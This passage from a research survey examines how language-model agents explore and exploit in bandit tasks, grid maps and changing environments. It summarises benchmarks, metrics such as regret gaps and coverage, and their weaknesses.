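When GPT-4 answered with probabilities, it avoided suffix failures but kept spreading its presses across the buttons, and earned less than Greedy. Only the last setup in the table avoided both problems. In a follow-up with 200 rounds and 40 runs per setup, suffix failures occurred in 3% of runs with the summary and 12% with the full list. This difference, about one run versus five, could easily be due to chance, so the case for the summary is weaker than the table suggests.

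GreedyFrac is the hardest of the three to interpret. Plain GPT-4 picked the leading button in 46% of rounds, less often than Thompson sampling did, yet it almost completely neglected at least one button. Too much greed alone therefore can't explain its failures.

Early commitment also appears outside the button game. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents spent 50 rounds delegating work to one of two peers. In most of the 30 runs, they chose the better peer either almost every time or almost never, whereas UCB reliably concentrated on the better one. *DORA Explorer* (2026) still reports suffix failures alongside regret, which is useful because *When Greedy Wins* (2025) found that training on bandit rewards could lower regret while making suffix failures more common.

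### BanditBench and the growth of regret

A single five-button game is limited evidence about how well an agent explores. *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced BanditBench, which has 16 ordinary bandit tasks and two *contextual* ones. The ordinary tasks vary in the number of options (5 or 20), how hard the options are to tell apart, the type of reward and the type of option name, with two settings for each. In the contextual tasks, the best option depends on information that changes each round. The agent recommends one of 10 or 30 films to a new user each time, given the user's age, occupation, location and five numbers that encode the user's taste. It has to apply what it learns from one user to others.

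The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 models several kinds of help. One was a summary of each option's average reward and number of tries. Another, "algorithm-guided support", added the two quantities that UCB sums, the estimated reward and the bonus for uncertainty. They also fine-tuned the smaller model, Flash, on records of UCB's choices. They scored each agent by its win rate, the percentage of comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more reward.

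| Agent | Ordinary bandits | Contextual bandits |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, full history | 27.7 | 0.0 |
| Flash, algorithm-guided support | 32.2 | 46.4 |
| Flash, best fine-tuned version | 65.6 | 89.3 |
| Pro, full history | 45.5 | 7.1 |
| Pro, summary | 60.0 | – |
| Pro, algorithm-guided support | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| UCB | 90.6 | 96.4 |

In the ordinary bandits, a summary helped Pro as much as the UCB quantities did. In the film task, where no simple summary exists, the UCB quantities made a very large difference. But the model then only had to add two numbers per film and pick the largest total, so the harness did much of the exploration. The fine-tuned version that scored 89.3 also received these quantities while it played.

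Nie and colleagues also examined how regret grew, by fitting the curve

f(T) = c (ln T)^α / Δ + bT + d

to each agent's regret over T rounds, where Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options. The term bT is a loss that continues at the same rate however long the game lasts. In the five-button game, where a wrong press costs 0.2, b = 0.02 would mean that the agent still presses a wrong button in 10% of rounds. A good learner should have b = 0 and a small α. Pro came close to this with a summary or algorithm-guided support, as did the fine-tuned Flash, while the much smaller Gemma models had roughly linear regret with nearly every kind of help.

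The fit is useful but can't always separate the two kinds of growth. Around round T, the term (ln T)^α grows about as fast as T raised to the power α / ln T. At 400 rounds, ln T is about 6, so a curve with α = 6 and b = 0 looks like a straight line there. Direct counts are easier to interpret. On the tasks with all-or-nothing rewards, UCB's share of best choices rose from 32.7% at round 100 to 65.0% at round 1,000. Flash with a summary barely improved over the same rounds, from 9.3% to 10.7%.

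### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists distinguish two ways in which people explore. In *directed* exploration, a person favours options that would be more informative. In *random* exploration, choices simply become noisier. To separate them, researchers fit a formula that predicts each choice from the results so far. A common version makes the probability of choosing option k proportional to

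exp(β [Qₖ + φSₖ + ρrₖ])

where Qₖ is the estimated average reward of the option and Sₖ is the uncertainty of that estimate. The term rₖ is 1 if the agent chose the same option last time and 0 otherwise. A lower β means more random choice, a higher φ means more directed exploration, and a higher ρ means more repetition.

Suppose option A has an estimated reward of 10 with uncertainty 1, and option B has 8 with uncertainty 3. Ignoring repetition, an agent with β = 0.4 and φ = 1 values both at 11 and picks B half the time. An agent with β = 0.1 and φ = 0 picks B 45% of the time because its choices are noisy. The two agents look alike here, but if the uncertainties are swapped, the directed agent picks B only 17% of the time, while the noisy one still picks it 45% of the time. The fit therefore needs many choices made under different levels of uncertainty.

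*Comparing Exploration–Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to models and to existing records of human play. In one task, 45 people played ten-round games with two options whose average rewards were fixed. In the other, 31 people played 300 rounds with four options whose average rewards drifted. The table shows the estimated φ and total regret. It includes two pairs of ordinary and reasoning models, each pair from the same developer.

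| Agent | Two fixed options: φ | Regret | Four drifting options: φ | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1.08 | 11.3 | 0.88 | 1,509 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.26 | 13.5 | −7.98 | 3,599 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 2.56 | 14.1 | −4.19 | 1,804 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.22 | 10.9 | −4.42 | 3,089 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 3.61 | 14.0 | −2.46 | 1,532 |
| UCB | 1.40 | 14.7 | −9.98 | 2,308 |
| Thompson sampling | −1.84 | 18.4 | −13.18 | 3,088 |

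The reasoning models had a higher φ than their ordinary counterparts in both tasks. In the ten-round game, the extra exploration didn't help, and DeepSeek-R1 had more regret than DeepSeek-V3. Ten rounds leave little time to use what an agent learns by exploring. In the drifting game, the reasoning models had about half the regret of the ordinary ones, and DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched the humans.

A negative φ in the drifting game may show that an agent misjudges which options are more uncertain, rather than that it doesn't seek information. Zhang and colleagues interpret the negative values as a failure of directed exploration, but UCB's φ is about −10 even though it adds a bonus for uncertainty by design. This is probably because the formula's Sₖ accounts for drift, so an option becomes more uncertain while the agent isn't choosing it. UCB's bonus assumes fixed rewards and depends mainly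 on how often it has tried each option. The prompt may have contributed to the models' negative values, since it told them only that the machines "provide uncertain rewards over time".

The estimate of random exploration has a similar weakness, because β is affected by every choice that the formula fails to predict. *Random Exploration is Random* suggests that some of this apparent noise may be structured behaviour that the usual formulas are too simple to describe. A more flexible model can test this. If people's choices are still less predictable in longer games under that model, the simplicity of the usual formulas can't fully explain the extra variability, and some of it is probably true randomness.

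Besides reducing uncertainty, a useful experiment can open up further discoveries. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared LLMs with humans in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements to discover new ones. Most of the models relied mainly on uncertainty. Humans balanced it with *empowerment*, an element's potential to lead to further discoveries, and did better than every model except OpenAI's o1.

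### Exploring without a task

In a bandit, the agent knows every option from the start. In a web shop or an unfamiliar building, it first has to find out what it can do. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, measured this with *exploration checkpoint coverage*. For each simulated environment, a program lists the places, the important objects and the actions that work on them. Coverage is the share of these checkpoints that the agent reaches, observes or successfully tries:

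coverage = checkpoints covered / all checkpoints

The program checks this by matching text in the environment's responses, so it doesn't need a model as a judge. An agent that covers 30 of an environment's 40 checkpoints has a coverage of 75%.

The agents had up to 100 steps to explore, with no task to complete, in three environments: a household, a science laboratory and a crafting game. Each agent then wrote a summary of what it had learned. A fixed model, Qwen3-4B, attempted tasks with and without that summary, and the difference in its success rate measured how useful the exploration had been.

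| Explorer | Average coverage | Change in later success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |

Training on task success reduced coverage in both Qwen models. In one bedroom, a model trained this way looked around once, covered nothing and stopped. A model also rewarded for coverage took 49 steps and reached 87%. It learned that it could carry only one object at a time and had to open a drawer to see the contents. Such details matter in later tasks. In a kitchen task, the agent without such knowledge spent its last steps repeating a command to cool a mug in the fridge, which failed each time because the agent wasn't standing at the fridge.

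*What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) tested what agents had learned about their environments and likewise found that their knowledge was limited mainly by too little exploration, rather than by poor retrieval from memory.

### When more coverage isn't better

The two explorers with the highest coverage in the table were also the most useful, but among the five small models, the two with the highest coverage, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, caused the largest losses. Five models are too few to show that higher coverage caused those losses. The explorers also wrote their own summaries, so part of Claude's advantage may come from better writing. Still, the losses show that partial exploration can be worse than none. In a separate test in the household, summaries based on only ten steps also lowered success, even when they came from the better-trained explorer.

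Coverage counts every checkpoint equally and ignores what the agent has to do next. *Clearing the Fog* (2026) proposes a metric that measures breadth and depth separately and combines both with the task reward. In a simulated web shop, a product adds to breadth when it appears in search results, and to depth only if the agent opens its page. An agent that scrolls past 200 products without opening any would have high breadth and no depth.

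Even a simple count of the options tried can mislead if the agent has other information. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested different labels for the three options of a bandit. When the labels "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" were accurate, Qwen3-32B went straight to the best option and had a regret of 0.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the first and last labels swapped, its regret was 0.79. With meaningless labels it was 0.16, about the same as UCB's 0.15. Trying a single option therefore worked perfectly when the labels were accurate but very badly when they were swapped. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite was much less affected, with a regret of 0.13 for accurate labels and 0.27 for swapped ones.

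Austin and colleagues also found that models explored far more when all the rewards were negative, even though the gaps between the options were the same. A test with only positive rewards might underestimate how readily a model explores in other settings.

*Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that exploring broadly has a downside. It simulates a laboratory search in which an agent has 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The agent can use each measurement to test a new candidate or re-test an old one, and it nominates one candidate at the end. *Exploration loss* is the gap between the best candidate overall and the best one the agent measured. *Selection loss* is the gap between the best one it measured and the one it nominated.

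On the artificial version of the problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its measurements for re-tests. Its nominations were worth 7.69 on average, out of a possible 8.76. About 0.69 of the 1.07 shortfall was exploration loss and 0.38 was selection loss. A simple rule that re-tested its leading candidate more often had a similar exploration loss, 0.67, but a selection loss of only 0.23. Gemini explored widely enough but re-tested too little to filter out lucky readings. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 re-tested too much, using 75% to 94% of their measurements for re-tests, and had exploration losses of 0.94 to 1.04.

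All five models in the study, including GPT-6.1 Sol, nominated worse candidates than the simple rule did. The comparison slightly favours the rule, because Karim and Keon chose its number of re-tests after seeing which worked best. The best share of measurements to use for re-tests also depends on the problem. On real data for the protein GB1, the same rule did best when that share was only about 1%.

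An agent that tests few new candidates may be struggling to name usable ones rather than reluctant to explore. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 tested an average of 2.4 different candidates in 60 measurements, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tested 3.9. Most of the new candidates such agents named were unusable, and the simulation rejected them. When given a list of untried candidates, both models re-tested less, and most of the gap between their final choices and the simple rule's disappeared.

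## Telling exploration errors from exploitation errors

Suppose the booking agent pays $850 for the trip to Denver, when the cheapest flight and hotel that suit the traveller cost $700 together. The agent may never have seen the $700 combination because it searched only one airport, or it may have had the combination in its search results and overlooked it. The traveller loses $150 either way, but searching more widely would help only in the first case.

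Regret can't distinguish exploration errors from exploitation errors, and counting the options an agent tried measures only exploration. Researchers can tell the two apart by calculating the best result the agent could have achieved with the information it had, or by testing exploration and exploitation separately. They can also look for moves that serve neither purpose.

### Splitting regret into two gaps

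Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, compare three quantities from one episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task. R is the reward that the agent earned. R* is the highest reward that anyone could earn, and R′ is the highest reward that anyone could earn using only what the agent has seen so far. Two gaps follow:

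exploration gap = R* − R′

exploitation gap = R′ − R

The exploration gap is the reward lost because the agent lacks information, and the exploitation gap is the reward lost because it doesn't make full use of the information it has. Their sum is the regret, R* − R. If the cheapest suitable trip in the booking agent's search results cost $760, its exploration gap is $60, its exploitation gap is $90 and its regret is $150.

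In the researchers' own example, an agent moves through a small network of places where the most it can earn is 15.

| | Best possible (R*) | Best with what it has seen (R′) | Earned (R) | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First episode | 15 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Second episode | 15 | 12 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

In the second episode, the agent takes an unfamiliar route. It earns only 3, but it learns enough to earn 12 next time. Regret rises from 6 to 12, but the exploration gap falls from 6 to 3 because the agent now knows more.

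The exploitation gap of 9 isn't a mistake, because the agent couldn't have used information before finding it, and exploring often means giving up immediate reward. A large exploitation gap is therefore evidence of poor choices only if the agent was trying to earn as much as it could.

Grams and colleagues tested 11 language models, all from 2024 or earlier, in mazes and in Treasure Rooms, a grid of rooms containing balls worth 1 to 10 points. The agent can collect up to three balls per episode, and the balls return to the same places for the next one. The instructions told the agent to explore and gather information about the balls. The table shows some of the rewards from the last Treasure Rooms episode, as shares of the maximum, and the share of rooms each agent visited.

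| Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Random walk | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

o1-mini and GPT-4o had almost the same regret for opposite reasons. o1-mini had found nearly all the valuable balls and was still looking around, as instructed. GPT-4o mostly went back to balls it already knew. Only o1-mini, Mistral Large and Gemini 1.5 Pro had clearly smaller exploration gaps than an agent that walked at random. All the models did worse in the mazes, where an early turn limits what the agent can reach later.

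The instructions affected the two gaps differently. When the researchers told Mistral Large to exploit, its exploitation gap stayed very small, so it could use what it had seen. When they told it to explore without mentioning the task, it gave up more reward than under the original instructions but learned about as much, since its exploration gap was about the same. Neither regret nor the number of rooms visited would have shown this.

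### When the best use of the evidence is hard to calculate

The method depends on knowing R′. In Treasure Rooms, a program can find it exactly by searching for the route that collects the most valuable known balls within the step limit. Grams and colleagues call this program an *optimal exploitation oracle*. They acknowledge that relying on an oracle is a strong assumption and that computing R′ is intractable in many environments. But they argue that accurate measurement requires an oracle, and that researchers who know everything about an environment can often write the ideal strategy in advance.

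The researchers tried replacing the program with a capable language model, Llama 3.3 70B, but it couldn't measure R′ reliably. Even a moderate error can make better exploration look worse. Suppose that, in the second episode above, the model earns only 8 from knowledge that is worth 12. The exploration gap is then 15 − 8 = 7 and the exploitation gap is 8 − 3 = 5. The exploration gap seems to have grown from 6 to 7, when it really shrank to 3. The two gaps still add up to 12, because R′ cancels out of the sum, so the total doesn't reveal the error.

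Suppose rewards are random and an agent has pressed each of the five buttons ten times. The best button paid 4 times, and another paid 6 times. An agent that used this evidence perfectly would choose the other button and lose 0.2 per round on average. Grams and colleagues would count this loss as part of the exploration gap, because more presses would have corrected it. Karim and Keon would count it as selection loss, because the agent had already tried the best button and failed to pick it. Results from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable when rewards are noisy.

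For a real booking, the exploitation gap may still be measurable, but the exploration gap is not, because nobody can list every offer on the open web and R* is therefore unknown. The exploitation gap needs only the agent's search results and its purchase. If the traveller's wishes are clear enough to code, a program could check every combination in those results and find, for example, that the agent overpaid by $90.

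R′ is hardest to define when the agent has to generalise. If an agent has recommended films to 200 people and now meets a new one, the best use of that evidence depends on which statistical method suits the data. A strong method can't establish the ideal recommendation, but if it yields more reward than the agent got from the same evidence, the agent could have earned at least that much more.

### Giving the model the evidence

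In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) give a model a record of past choices and rewards and ask only for the best next choice. Every model receives the same evidence, so poor exploration can't explain a wrong answer. The same method is useful for studying agents whose environment changes.

The simplest of these tests uses five buttons. The model is given a record of every button's reward in every round and has to name the button with the highest average so far. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did poorly, especially when the record was long or the top two averages were close. GPT-5-mini answered every question correctly. Some of the failures that Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw in the five-button game therefore probably came from misreading the record rather than from exploring too little.

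In a harder version, the best button depends on a list of numbers on a screen. Each button's average payment is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant, and the model has to work out the pattern from noisy examples. Harris and Slivkins compared the models with linear regression, a standard method for estimating such weights. With two numbers and two buttons, GPT-5 models generally did better than GPT-4 models of similar size, but none beat regression. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-5.2 when it could write and run Python code, but this raised the cost of the experiment from a few dollars to about $70 and the running time from under five minutes to more than six hours.

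Regression had an unfair advantage in that test because the rewards followed exactly the kind of formula it fits. The researchers therefore added a test that described a room in words and based the rewards on combinations of objects. For example, using a tool earned a high reward if the tool was a key and a chest was on the table, unless a bear was in the room. Linear regression can't represent such rules properly and chose the best action in only about 70% of cases. Every version of GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o still did worse. GPT-4o with a code interpreter did worst, so access to code isn't enough if the model chooses an unsuitable analysis.

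The researchers then used the film task from BanditBench, with 20 films to choose from. The models saw 200 past rounds, either in full or in one of three shortened forms. The table shows the average reward on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Evidence in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| All past rounds | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| The 10 most similar past users | 3.83 | 3.86 |
| Averages for 10 groups of users | 2.45 | 2.59 |
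| Averages for the 5 most similar of 40 groups | 3.57 | 3.65 |

Linear regression earned 4.06. With the full record, the larger model did much better than the smaller one. When the harness selected the ten most similar users, the two models performed almost equally well. The larger model's advantage therefore came mostly from finding the relevant evidence, which a few lines of code could do for both models. Both models did worse with averages for ten broad groups, presumably because the averages hid the differences in taste that matter for a recommendation.

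A model could pass these tests and still exploit poorly when it has much more evidence about some options than others. In the button and room tests, the record includes the reward of every option in every round, but an agent that gathers its own evidence sees only the rewards of the options it chose. It might have 90 results for one button and 2 for another, and must decide how far to trust the 2.

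### Asking only for candidates

Harris and Slivkins also tested exploration by itself, in tasks with too many options to try them all. One task has 1,682 films and lasts 1,000 rounds, so an algorithm like UCB couldn't try each film even once. The model proposes a short list of films before the first round, and UCB then chooses only from that list for all 1,000 rounds. UCB's reward measures how good the list was.

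With lists of ten films, Mistral-7B's choices scored 735 and Qwen-2.5's scored 672, compared with 570 for random lists. With 19 films, the two models scored 675 and 678, compared with 600 for a random list and 617 for a list with one film from each genre. Most users had rated only a small share of the films, so the researchers estimated the missing ratings. A different estimation method reduced the models' lead over the genre list from about 60 points to between 31 and 36.

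The other tasks have no fixed list of options. In one, GPT-4o reads the summary of a scientific paper and proposes titles. The reward is how close a title is in meaning to the real one. For papers on general relativity, GPT-4o's lists of five titles scored 0.68. A search that picked five suitable titles from other papers scored 0.40, and GPT-4o scored 0.36 when given only the field. In another task, models had to guess a contrarian answer to a philosophical question. They scored about 0.5 to 0.6, while random points in the space of possible meanings scored below 0.1.

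Language models are clearly useful for narrowing down a very large set of options, but it is less clear whether this counts as exploration. A single title from GPT-4o scored 0.63 on the relativity papers, only 0.05 less than a list of five. A single title leaves no options to compare by trial, so most of the success came from understanding the summary. UCB did all the learning from rewards. A good list lowers the exploration gap before the agent has taken any action, but it isn't evidence that the model would try something new at the right time.

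### Four situations on a grid

One of the methods above requires knowing the best use of the agent's evidence, and the other requires separate tests for each skill. Researchers often lack these. In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) use only the moves that an agent makes during a task. They look for moves that no reasonable strategy would include, rather than comparing the agent's moves with an ideal strategy.

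The agent moves around a grid that it can't see as a whole. When it enters a cell, it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a sub-task. The sub-tasks form a *task graph*, in which some must be completed before others. To make tomato pasta with cheese, for instance, a cook first combines pasta and sauce and then adds the cheese. When the agent finds a sub-task, it learns which others come directly before and after it, but not where they are. If it hasn't completed the necessary earlier sub-tasks, it has to come back later. It succeeds when it completes the final sub-task, the goal.

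In the main experiments, the graphs had four, six or eight sub-tasks with meaningless four-character names such as D7UX, so that the agent couldn't guess the order from general knowledge. The agent could take up to three steps for each open cell on the map.

Two sets of places determine what a sensible agent could be doing at any moment. A sub-task is *pending* if the agent has found it and can complete it as soon as it returns. A *frontier* cell is one that the agent knows it can enter but hasn't yet visited. There are four cases:

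| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is pending | Frontier cells | Exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal | Exploitation error |
| Other sub-tasks are pending and no frontier cells remain | Pending sub-tasks | Exploitation error |
| Other sub-tasks are pending and frontier cells remain | Both kinds of place | Both errors |

In the last case, an agent with a pending sub-task may sensibly go back to complete it or take a small detour past some unseen cells. Park and colleagues accept either move, because which is better depends on unseen parts of the map. If the agent does neither, they can't tell which it should have done, so they count the move as both an exploration error and an exploitation error.

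Each rate is the number of errors divided by the number of steps at which that kind of action was appropriate. Suppose an agent makes 6 errors in 60 steps with nothing pending, 3 in 30 mixed steps, where both kinds of action are appropriate, and 2 in 10 steps with the goal pending. Its exploration error is (6 + 3) / (60 + 30) = 0.10, and its exploitation error is (3 + 2) / (30 + 10) = 0.125. Three of the five exploitation errors are also exploration errors, so the two rates aren't fully separate.

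### Gain and the stale score

Park and colleagues first check for *gain* to decide whether a move is wasted. A move has gain if it enters a useful destination or shortens the distance to at least one. A move without gain is an error. If there is only one useful destination, a move with gain is always acceptable.

With several destinations, this test is too lenient. An agent standing between two frontier cells, one to the left and one to the right, gets closer to one of them with every step. It could pace back and forth forever without making an error. The researchers therefore add a *stale score*, which measures repetition since the agent last made progress by entering a frontier cell or completing a pending sub-task:

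S = c + e + n

The first term, c, counts closed loops in the agent's path. It equals the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used, minus the number of different cells it has visited, plus 1. The second term, e, counts every use of a connection after the first two, and n counts every visit to a cell after the first two. The first two uses are not counted because an agent may need to enter a dead end and come out again. When there are several destinations, a move with gain is an error if it raises S.

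Consider an agent that walks around a square of four cells it already knows, with frontier cells on all sides so that every step brings it closer to one of them. Counting the starting cell as a visit, the score develops as follows:

| Steps taken | Loops (c) | Extra uses of connections (e) | Extra visits (n) | Stale score (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (one lap) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
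| 8 (two laps) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 12 (three laps) | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |

The fourth step closes the loop, so S rises to 1. During the second lap, the agent uses each connection only for the second time, and S stays at 1 until the agent reaches its starting cell for the third time. From the ninth step on, S rises with every step because each one repeats both a connection and a cell too often.

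The method counts two errors in the first eight steps, although none of the eight achieved anything. Park and colleagues deliberately made it cautious to avoid penalising an agent for an unusual strategy. As a result, an agent can have a low error rate without moving efficiently. It may take a very long route to a frontier cell and make no errors, as long as each step brings it closer to something useful.

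The metric may also count an error when the agent hasn't made one. The definition of gain uses the shortest distance between two cells but doesn't specify whether the path can cross cells the agent hasn't seen. If it can, an agent that follows the only route it knows could be marked as making an error for missing a shortcut it couldn't have known about.

### Exploration errors and success

Park and colleagues tested 13 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4.1 nano to Claude Opus 4.6. A linear fit of success rate against the logarithm of exploration error had an R² of 0.947, accounting for about 95% of the variation in success between models. For the logarithm of exploitation error, R² was 0.006. The researchers conclude that low exploration error strongly predicts success.

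The task's design accounts for part of this result, as the paper partly acknowledges. An agent can't succeed without finding the goal and the sub-tasks leading to it, however well it uses the information it has. An agent that finds few sub-tasks also has few opportunities to misuse them, so it can fail nearly every time and still have a low exploitation error.

Failure also raises the exploration error directly. Suppose two agents each make 5 errors in their first 50 steps while nothing is pending. One then finds what it needs and soon finishes. The other gets stuck and wastes its next 50 steps, so its error rate rises to 55 / 100 = 0.55, while the successful agent's stays at about 0.10. Getting stuck is a failure of exploration, but the high error rate and the failed run then largely measure the same event. A fairer test of whether the error rate predicts success would calculate it on some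 maps and compare it with success on others.

The sample of thirteen models is also small, and several are different sizes of the same model. Stronger models may explore better and also do better at everything else the task requires.

Other evidence suggests that exploration matters in practice but isn't always the main problem. *Aegis* (2025) sorted the failures of agents that used tools for tasks such as finding files or medical records. Failures to gather critical information made up 30% of the total for GPT-4.1, 27% for GPT-4.1 mini and 29% for o3. The rest came from poor use of information or from running out of resources. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tested six web agents and added plausible wrong items as distractors. When the number of distractors rose from one to three, the two strongest agents lost about 10% of their exploration success, while the other four lost 26% to 49%.

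The exploitation measure also has a weakness, because it did not clearly track how much exploitation a map required when Park and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on varied maps. Exploration error did rise, as it should, on maps that required more exploration. The researchers suggest that a few different moves can send an agent into quite different situations, which makes the error rates noisy. They also advise against ranking agents by these rates alone, because each agent's path determines how many steps fall into each of the four cases.

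The method can still reveal differences that the success rate does not show. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both reached the goal in every run. In the first half of a run, they used similar shares of their steps purely for exploration. After that, Gemini kept visiting new cells, while Claude tended to go directly to places it knew. In one case, Claude avoided unseen cells even though a route through them was equally short, so it missed information it could have gained without extra steps.

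### Prompts, memory and meaningful names

Park and colleagues also tried to change the two errors separately. They added one sentence to GPT-4.1's instructions, telling it to favour exploration, favour exploitation or balance the two.

| Instruction | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.143 | 63% |
| Explore | 0.099 | 0.130 | 80% |
| Exploit | 0.152 | 0.129 | 50% |
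| Balance | 0.104 | 0.149 | 72% |

The researchers conclude that each instruction reduces the corresponding error. The evidence is reasonable for exploration but weak for exploitation, because the instruction to explore lowered exploitation error by practically the same amount as the instruction to exploit. The success rates are consistent with 54 runs per instruction. With that many runs, the rise from 63% to 80% is about two standard errors, so it may be partly due to chance.

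Giving the agent a better memory had a larger effect. The harness added a summary of the agent's past observations to every prompt, listing the cells visited, the frontier cells, the known obstacles and the sub-tasks that were ready to complete. The agent had already received all of this information, but in separate messages over many steps.

| Model and harness | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Steps in successful runs |
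|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, basic | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1, with summary | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, basic | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, with summary | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

GPT-4.1's exploration error without any help is 0.297 in the memory experiment but 0.123 in the comparison of instructions, although its success rate is 63% in both. The April 2026 version of the paper doesn't explain the difference. The memory experiment used 27 runs per setup and the other comparison may include additional runs, but that alone probably isn't the reason. If half of the 54 runs averaged 0.297, a plain average over all of them would be at least about 0.149, even if the other half contained no errors. The summary reduces GPT-4.1's error by 57% from 0.123 or by 82% from 0.297, so the exact size of the improvement is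 uncertain.

The summary also lists almost exactly the destinations that the error measure uses, so lower error rates are unsurprising. The higher success rates and shorter runs are more convincing evidence that the summary helped, and they suggest that much of what the method counted as poor exploration was poor record-keeping. The agent wandered through familiar cells because it had lost track of where it had been, and telling it to be more curious would not have fixed that. An exploration error identifies the kind of move that went wrong, but finding the cause takes a further experiment like this one.

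The last experiment replaced the meaningless codes with names such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta", using four maps and 20 runs per condition. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 9 runs instead of 3, and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. With so few runs, chance alone would produce a difference in success at least that large about 8% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in 5 runs in both conditions, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241 and its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015.

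Familiar names can suggest which ingredient to look for next, but they can also mislead an agent into assuming, for example, that the sauce and the cheese must be close together on the map. Most real tasks have meaningful names, so an agent's error rates on coded maps may differ considerably from those on real tasks.

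## Adaptability when the environment changes

Most of the bandits and maps described so far stay the same throughout a run, so what an agent learns early remains true. Suppose the booking agent learns from twenty purchases that one airline's cheapest fare includes a suitcase, and the airline then drops the free suitcase without notice. The agent's records were accurate when it made them, but relying on them now would lead it to choose the wrong fare.

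*Adaptability* is the ability to notice that the environment has changed and revise one's choices accordingly. It requires an agent to give up something it had good reason to believe, which distinguishes it from generalisation, robustness and learning in a fixed environment. An agent that books trains well after practising only on flights is generalising to a new task, because what it learned about flights is still true. An agent that carries on as before when the airline redesigns its web page is robust to an irrelevant change. An agent that works out the suitcase rule for the first time is learning a fixed environment.

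Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, describe the difficulty as deciding which past evidence is still valid. A longer record is generally better evidence in a fixed environment, but a change makes part of the record obsolete, at least until the old conditions return. They consider agents whose underlying model stays fixed, so all adaptation must come from what the harness puts in the prompt. Older research usually let the agent retrain. In the grid world of *NovGrid* (2022), an agent trained with a standard algorithm needed about 300,000 further steps to settle after a change to the doors and keys. A language model agent often has fewer than a hundred decisions in which to adapt.

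### Measuring a drop and a recovery

Suppose two agents each complete eight batches of bookings, and a hidden rule changes after the fourth. Each batch is scored as a percentage of the best possible reward for that batch.

| Agent | Batches 1–4 | Batch 5 | Batch 6 | Batch 7 | Batch 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 each | 30 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 67.5 |
| B | 90 each | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 67.5 |

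The *drop* is the fall in score right after the change, 50 points for A and 45 for B. *Recovery time* is how long an agent takes to return to within a chosen distance of its earlier score. If that distance is 10 points, A recovers in the third batch after the change and B never does. The final shortfall is 10 points for A and 45 for B.

Only A adapted, yet A and B have the same average reward, which is why Run and Ding consider that metric insufficient. The drop would also be misleading, since it slightly favours B. An agent that scored 20 in every batch would have no drop, because it never learned a rule that could become outdated.

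These scores don't show how long an agent takes to detect a change. Agent A may have detected the change in batch 5 and then needed two batches to learn the new rule, or it may have detected the change only in batch 6. Finding out requires other evidence, such as the point at which the agent repeats an old test or its answer to a direct question. Run and Ding recommend measuring how many real changes an agent detects, how many of its alarms are false, and how long detection takes.

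Terms differ between studies. *NovelGym* (2024) calls the drop "novelty impact". *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) calls it "resilience" and measures it before the agent has adapted, so a high value is bad. *NovGrid* uses "resilience" for a comparison between the unadapted agent and a random one. If random choice scored 10 in batch 5, agent A's resilience would be 50 by one definition and 20 by the other.

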